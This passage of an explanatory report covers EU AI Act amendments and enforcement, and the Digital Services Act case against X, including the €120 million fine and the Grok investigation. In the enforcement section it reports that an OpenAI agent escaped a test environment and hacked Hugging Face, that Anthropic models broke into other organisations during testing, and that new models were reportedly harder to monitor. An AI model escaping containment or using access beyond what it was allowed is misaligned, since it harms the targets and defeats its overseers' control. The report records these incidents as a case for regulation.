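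Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Talks with the governments then collapsed over the rules for machinery and medical devices. Negotiators reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May 2026, and the amendments, the first since the Act's adoption, came into force on 27 July. DLA Piper sets out the new timetable:

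| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The amendments also extend some of the relief for small businesses to slightly larger ones and give the AI Office more power over AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. One change makes the Act stricter by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

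The result is nearly the reverse of what the State Department wanted in 2023. The EU postponed many of its rules on uses of AI, the kind American officials preferred, and kept its rules on AI models on schedule.

### The evidence on costs

Three years after the State Department's warning, nobody has shown how much the Act costs companies or whether it favours large ones. The Commission says that signing the code reduces administrative work, but its page on the code gives no figures. Stanford's 2023 estimates were for its own proposed disclosures, not the adopted law.

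Companies' behaviour offers some indirect evidence. Small businesses and start-ups make up around half of the roughly 190 signatories of the code on AI-generated content, according to the CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. They presumably think they can comply, but their signatures reveal little about what compliance costs, or about companies that gave up on a product. Meta and Alphabet criticised rules that were predicted to help large companies. Their criticism doesn't refute that prediction, since a rule can cost a large company money and still hurt its smaller rivals more.

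Investment figures are weak evidence of the AI Act's effect. In 2024, American private investment in generative AI exceeded that of China, the EU and the UK combined by $25.4 billion, up from $21.8 billion in 2023, according to testimony published by the House Energy and Commerce Democrats. Most of that gap existed before the Act came into force in August 2024, and the comparison includes two countries outside the EU. Expectations of regulation might still have put off some investors, but these figures don't separate that effect from the effect of America's larger supply of venture capital. The amendments don't settle the question either, because lawmakers could take complaints about costs seriously without anyone having measured those costs.

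### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

In July, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. These incidents strengthen the argument for regulating development, because a law that covered only customers' uses would have missed them. They also expose a gap in the AI Act, which generally exempts testing before a model's release. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026),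 which summarises a Euronews report.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, which covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported. In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

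Some European politicians think this is too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission followed up in November by asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

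As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

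## Twitter, X and the EU's rules for large platforms

Deutsch also reported on the EU's dealings with Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X the following July. Her coverage begins when Musk was still praising the DSA and ends in July 2024, when the Commission formally warned X that it was probably breaking the law. The Commission has since fined X €120 million, and the US government has asked an EU court for permission to support X's appeal.

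### The case for the rules and the charge of censorship

X and Meta know which posts their algorithms promote and which advertisers pay to reach whom, while researchers, regulators and users mostly have to guess. The Commission argues that the DSA narrows this gap through its duties on risk assessment, data access and moderation decisions. In October 2025, the Commission accused Meta and TikTok of making it hard for researchers to get data. Its head of technology policy, Henna Virkkunen, wrote that platforms must "open their systems to scrutiny", according to Manila Bulletin's *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules* (2025).

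Musk and Republican politicians in the US reply that a regulator that can fine a company 6% of its turnover can get lawful posts deleted without ordering it. A company that can't tell how much moderation the Commission will accept has a reason to remove more than the law requires, since wrongly deleting a post does it little harm. Large platforms also tend to apply one set of rules worldwide, so a change that satisfies the Commission can affect what Americans may post.

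The text of the DSA gives this argument some support. The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks that include negative effects on "civic discourse" and elections, and lawful posts can contribute to both. Defenders of the law answer that a platform can reduce such risks without deleting anything, for example by changing what its algorithm recommends, and that the DSA requires companies to consider freedom of expression when they choose their measures. But a post that the algorithm stops recommending still loses most of its audience. The two sides differ most over this duty to reduce risks, and less over requirements such as a searchable archive of advertisements, which is hard to describe as censorship.

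### Musk and the disinformation code

In May 2022, after agreeing to buy Twitter but before owning it, Musk met Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the DSA. Musk said the law was "exactly aligned" with his thinking, as Meyer (2023) recalled in the Fortune article *Europe says Twitter must do more to combat disinformation*. Deutsch wrote on Twitter in May 2022 that Musk and the EU agreed on opening up algorithms.

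That was fair at the time, because Musk had promised to publish the code that ranks posts, and the DSA requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations. But the two sides meant different things by openness. Twitter published part of its code in March 2023, which let programmers study the ranking method but not what it showed users. Researchers need data to study that, and Twitter had announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to the interface many of them used to collect posts.

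The same month, Twitter and other large companies filed their first reports under the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had also signed the code, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023). The code was voluntary and separate from the DSA, whose duties did not apply to the largest platforms until late August 2023. The Commission could therefore criticise a poor report but not fine a company for it.

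The Commission complained that Twitter had supplied "little specific information and no targeted data", according to Fox Business' *EU officials rebuke Twitter for failing to provide a full report*. Twitter said it was "making real advancements across the board". Deutsch, who covered the report, wrote on Twitter that it was worse than she had expected. Her two posts are the closest she has come to publicly stating views on platform policy, and she does not say in either whether she thinks the DSA is a good law.

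UTS (2023), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, was just as critical of the report. It found that Twitter had left out all the qualitative and quantitative reporting that the code had introduced in June 2022. AlgorithmWatch's *Platforms’ promises to researchers* (2023) concluded that platforms in general had done little to help researchers, despite their promises.

Fortune quoted Breton urging companies to follow the code "in anticipation of the obligations under the Digital Services Act". Twitter left the code in May 2023, and Breton responded that its obligations remained and that it could not hide from them. His comments support the law's critics because he treated a voluntary promise as preparation for a binding duty, but Twitter left without penalty, which supports the other side. In 2025 the Commission brought the code into the DSA's framework. Signing is still optional,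 but auditors now check whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they sign.

### The story of 5 July 2024

Deutsch had already changed beats when she and Samuel Stolton reported in July 2024 that X would soon receive a formal warning. Stolton and Deutsch (2024), in *Elon Musk could be the next target for EU’s big tech crackdown*, cited unnamed people familiar with the case, who expected Breton to announce the warning before the EU's summer recess. If X did not make changes, the Commission could issue a formal decision by the end of the year, which could lead to a fine.

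The Commission issued the warning a week later, on 12 July. Its preliminary findings dealt with the design of X's blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. TechCentral reported the Commission's view that the checkmark "deceives" users about which accounts they can trust. Stolton and Deutsch had written that the Commission would accuse X of "failing to combat dangerous content". The investigation, opened in December 2023, also covered illegal content and the manipulation of information, but the Commission left those questions for later.

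This error is more serious than an ordinary mistake because the censorship dispute is about whether the Commission is policing content or disclosure. The story also said that the DSA forces platforms to clamp down on misinformation, along with hate speech and terrorist propaganda, but the DSA doesn't ban misinformation, much of which is lawful. A reader who took the story literally would have found Musk's complaint more convincing than the findings justified.

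The Commission's decision also slipped by almost a year, to 5 December 2025. Firstpost's *As hope of US trade deal glimmers, EU stalls investigation* (2025) reported in July that the Commission had held back the case during trade talks with Washington, and that officials were handling decisions about American companies cautiously. Stolton and Deutsch could hardly have foreseen this before Donald Trump's re-election. They had written only that a decision "could" come in 2024, and they included the Commission's statement that it faced no time limit.

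Stolton, Deutsch and Nylen published the explainer *What US, EU Crackdowns on Big Tech Mean for Apple, Google, X* (2024) on the day of the warning. It is the last known story about X with Deutsch's by-line. Brussels Signal's *EU using illegal secret deals to censor social media, Elon Musk claims* (2024) reports that Musk claimed the same day that the Commission had offered X an "illegal secret deal" to quietly censor speech to avoid a fine, and that other platforms had accepted. Breton denied it and replied that X's own team had asked how a settlement would work.

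The DSA allows settlements in which a company offers commitments that the Commission can make binding. The Commission then announces them, as it did with TikTok that August over a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. Musk may have been describing an early discussion of this procedure, but he published no evidence of an offer of leniency in exchange for censorship.

### The €120 million fine

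The December 2025 decision was the first penalty under the DSA. Its three findings matched the warning of July 2024. Jackson and Szóka (2026), in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision*, go through each of them:

- **Checkmarks:** From 2009, a blue checkmark meant that Twitter had confirmed who was behind a prominent account. Under Musk, anyone could buy one, but it looked much the same and X still called the accounts "verified". The Commission considered this deceptive design.
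- **Advertisements:** People searching X's archive had to know an advertiser's username in advance, so they could not look up every advertisement on a topic. Results came in files that could take minutes to download, and some repeated an entry as many as 57 times, which made them too large for ordinary software to open.
- **Research data:** X put researchers off with high fees and burdensome applications, and rejected some requests on grounds that the law does not allow.

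Musk called the penalty "bullshit", while Virkkunen denied that it was censorship, according to Tech Digest's *EU fines X €120 million for violating Digital Services Act*.

X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court but agreed to make changes. On 15 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for its advertising archive and research data, according to Reuters' *EU accepts action plan by Elon Musk's X to become more transparent*. X promised better searches, free access to public data for eligible researchers, and terms that no longer forbid those researchers to collect it automatically. It has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with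 Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission approved it anyway after clarifying several points.

On 24 September 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X in court. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the department accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority over American companies outside its jurisdiction. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens. X has many users in the EU, so the Commission has a strong claim to regulate the service it offers them. The department's objection is stronger where a change made for European users also alters what Americans see.

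### The evidence for censorship

The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) sets out the fullest American case. It describes the fine as the culmination of a ten-year campaign to control online speech. That is hard to reconcile with the decision, which does not order X to remove any posts. According to Jackson and Szóka, more than thirty legal experts had written to the committee that the DSA gives the Commission no power to punish lawful speech.

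The committee also objects that the Commission fined X for refusing to hand over data about American content. Jackson and Szóka reply that American researchers had asked for data on risks within the EU. The committee cites a passage that is partly blacked out in the copy of the decision it released in January 2026, so the dispute can't be settled from that copy. The Commission published the 181-page decision in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

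Internal company documents the committee obtained by subpoena are better evidence. In one, TikTok staff described changes to the company's worldwide rules as "mainly related to compliance" with the DSA. The new rules covered "misinformation that undermines public trust", a category broad enough to include lawful opinion. Google staff wrote in 2023 that companies had no real choice about joining the EU's voluntary initiatives. In December 2022, after Commission officials asked platforms about an American documentary on vaccines, YouTube answered that it had removed the film.

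These documents show that officials pressed companies about lawful speech and that at least one company changed its global rules with the DSA in mind. They don't show that the Commission asked for each change. A cautious legal department may have gone further than the law required, which is itself what critics fear. Some of the exchanges also took place before the DSA applied, so they are evidence about officials' conduct more than about the law. Thunder's *Republican House Judiciary Committee Report Documents Political Censorship in EU*, which sides with the committee, quotes Regnier calling the committee's allegations "pure nonsense". His answer did not address the documents.

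Breton gave the critics their best example. On 12 August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Trump on X, he wrote to Musk that "spillovers" of harmful content into the EU could lead to measures under the DSA. He was warning a platform about a political interview in a country outside his authority. The Commission indicated that he had acted without approval, and it took no action over the interview. Courthouse News wrote in *EU tightens grip on Musk's X as digital showdown looms* that the warning "fell flat in some quarters". Breton resigned the next month, blaming Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. His letter showed that a commissioner would use the DSA this way, which makes it riskier for a rule to depend so heavily on the Commission's judgement.

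In December 2025, the US announced visa restrictions on Breton and four disinformation researchers, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Decision Behind €120M Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers*. The restrictions were meant to defend free speech, but they punished the researchers for their work on speech, even though they were private individuals with no power to enforce the DSA.

The Commission could ease some of the suspicion by being more open. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA is Enforced* points out that the Commission presumes the evidence in its DSA investigations should stay confidential. Companies have trade secrets to protect, but the law's opponents released the full reasons for the first DSA fine almost four months before the Commission did.

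### Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, to undress or sexualise real people, including children, in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, and whether X sent it a risk report before adding features that could greatly change the dangers on its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. After studying the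 companies' legal and technical links, Vergnolle concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system that the reports should have covered, though X might argue that the chatbot is a separate service.

House Republicans have criticised this investigation too, but the censorship charge is weakest here. Child sexual abuse material is illegal in both the EU and the United States, and a 2025 American law, the Take It Down Act, also makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of adults without their consent. The investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. Vergnolle worries that a regulator that can't act effectively on such clearly illegal images will struggle with anything more contested.

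The Commission has already moved on to harder cases. When it opened the Grok investigation, it also widened its inquiry into how X recommends posts. In November 2026 it made a preliminary finding against TikTok over the "rabbit holes" its main feed can create, as described in its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Lawful videos alone can create a rabbit hole, so any remedy there will test the critics' argument more directly than the checkmark case did.
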